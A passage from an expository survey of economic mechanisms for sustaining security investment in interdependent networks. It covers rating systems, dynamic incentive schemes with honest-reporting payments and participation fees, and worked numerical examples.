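If m is 0.1, the δ needed to sustain the Lindahl tax rises from 0.51 to 0.91. Members can also see cheating where there was none. If they make this mistake in 1% of periods and respond by ending the scheme for good, it will last 100 periods on average.

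*Accountability in Dynamic Networks* (2016) points out that most proofs of folk theorems assume monitoring, whereas agents in a distributed system learn about others only from their neighbours' messages. In the star, a leaf cannot see whether another leaf has paid, so it has to rely on the root, which receives the payments.

Ratings can pass this information on and direct the punishment at the agent responsible. *Designing Rating Systems to Promote Mutual Security for Interconnected Networks* (2012) applies the idea to the separately run networks that make up the internet. Each network has a rating based on its past security investment, and the others filter the traffic they send to it more or less carefully depending on that rating. A network that cuts its investment therefore receives worse protection, while the rest can go on protecting each other. This avoids the main drawback of suspending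 the scheme, but it works only if members can withhold protection from one network at a time.

### A network whose security changes over time

*A Dynamic Incentive Mechanism for Security in Networks of Interdependent Agents* (Farhadi, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2017) presents an efficient scheme that gives agents a reason to report honestly, satisfies their participation condition and balances its budget on average. Farhadi and colleagues contrast it with Naghizadeh and Liu's impossibility result, which they say does not hold in dynamic settings.

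In the model, each agent is either safe or unsafe in each period, and only the agent knows which. A safe agent can become unsafe through an attack from outside or through an unsafe neighbour. A network manager can treat one agent per period, which may make it safe again or keep it safe. An agent gets 1 from being safe and up to α more from having safe neighbours, where α is below 1. It gets the benefit from neighbours only if it is safe itself or under treatment.

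The manager needs honest reports to decide whom to treat. For example, suppose four agents form a ring, treatment always works, and attacks spread only between neighbours, with probability at most one half. The best policy is then to treat an agent at the end of the shortest run of unsafe agents. An ordinary Groves payment would not produce honest reports, because it would pay an agent the total value of the others, which depends on the agent's own state. The agent could therefore raise its payment by falsely claiming to be safe.

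Farhadi and colleagues instead infer an agent's state from other agents' reports in the following period. If all the agents it could have infected report that they are unsafe, the manager treats this as a sign that the agent was unsafe. Otherwise the manager treats the agent as having been safe. The payment depends on this signal and on the others' reports.

Suppose agent 1 can infect only agent 2, which is safe, not under treatment, and has no other neighbours. An outside attack hits agent 2 with probability 0.1, an unsafe agent 1 infects it with probability 0.5, and α is 0.5. Agent 2's value is 1.5 if agent 1 is safe and 1 if it is not. Leaving out discounting, the manager pays agent 1 a reward that depends on agent 2's next report:

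| Agent 1's true state | Chance that agent 2 is unsafe next period | Reward if agent 2 reports unsafe | Reward if agent 2 reports safe | Agent 1's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.50 |
| Unsafe | 55% | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

In both states, agent 1's expected reward equals agent 2's true value. Agent 1's own report affects its payoff only by changing whom the manager treats, so agent 1 does best by helping the manager choose well. As with single-period bets on correlated values, a weaker correlation requires larger stakes. If agent 1 infected agent 2 with probability 0.05, the gap between the two rewards would have to grow from 1.11 to 11.1.

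These rewards give each agent the value of the entire network, which creates a large deficit. The manager covers it by charging participation fees at the start. Each agent's fee is the average of the total rewards that the other agents expect to receive. After all payments, each agent expects to end up with the average value that the others get from the network. The fees can be very large. With ten identical agents, each pays nine times its own expected value from the whole life of the scheme. At δ = 0.99, that is 900 periods' worth of benefits. The agent must pay this in advance and trust the manager to return it.

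Agents decide whether to join ex ante, before they know their first security state. Farhadi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might stay out to avoid the fee while still benefiting from the others' safety, but they prove that agents will all join if they are patient enough.

Leaving is very unattractive for a patient agent in this model, because an unsafe agent never recovers unless the manager treats it. Suppose an outsider starts safe, all its neighbours stay safe, α is 0.5, and an outside attack hits it with probability 0.05 per period. Its average discounted value falls from 1.03 at δ = 0.9 to 0.25 at δ = 0.99 and 0.03 at δ = 0.999. As long as the scheme keeps the other agents safe some of the time, a sufficiently patient agent prefers to join, even if the manager would keep treating the others without it. But the fees also grow without limit as δ approaches 1.

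*A Dynamic Mechanism for Security Management in Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, by Navabi and Nayyar, extends the scheme to other kinds of dependence between agents. In one of its examples, an untreated agent can recover by itself. If it does so with probability 0.2 in each period when no new attack hits it, the same outsider is safe 79% of the time in the long run and has an average value of about 1.19, so staying out is no longer worthless to a patient agent.

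Navabi and Nayyar secure participation with a shutdown rule. If any agent opts out at the start, the coordinator provides no security to anyone and collects no payments. Agents then join if they each expect to do at least as well under the efficient policy as with no policy, which is again individual rationality. The rule depends on the coordinator's willingness to abandon everyone who agreed to join. The proof of participation in *An Efficient Dynamic Allocation Mechanism for Security in Networks* (Farhadi, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the original scheme, relies on the same response.

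The dynamic scheme is consistent with the static theorem because the two differ in what happens when an agent leaves. In the theorem, an agent that leaves can still invest in its own protection, and the others continue to invest for themselves. In the dynamic scheme, the manager controls the treatment and can withhold it, either from the agent that leaves or from everyone. The shortfall in the star arises even when the designer knows every agent's costs, so better information cannot remove it. If the star's agents repeated the same game and never punished a departure, an efficient scheme would still need an outside subsidy of 0.130 each period.

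Navabi and Nayyar also assume that agents make one binding decision at the start. Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *A Dynamic Adverse Selection Multiagent Model with Off-Menu Actions*, instead let agents make participation decisions over time. Their designer has to plan for departures by choosing an "off-switch function" for each agent along with the rules for its tasks.

Even if the budget balances on average and agents expect to gain when they join, an agent may pay its fee and then receive small rewards, or the manager may owe more than it collected in fees. The 2019 version of the scheme reduces this risk by basing payments on an agent's reputation. This spreads each reward or charge over several periods, so lucky and unlucky signals tend to cancel out. If agents are patient enough, the scheme comes close to satisfying participation and budget balance in every case.
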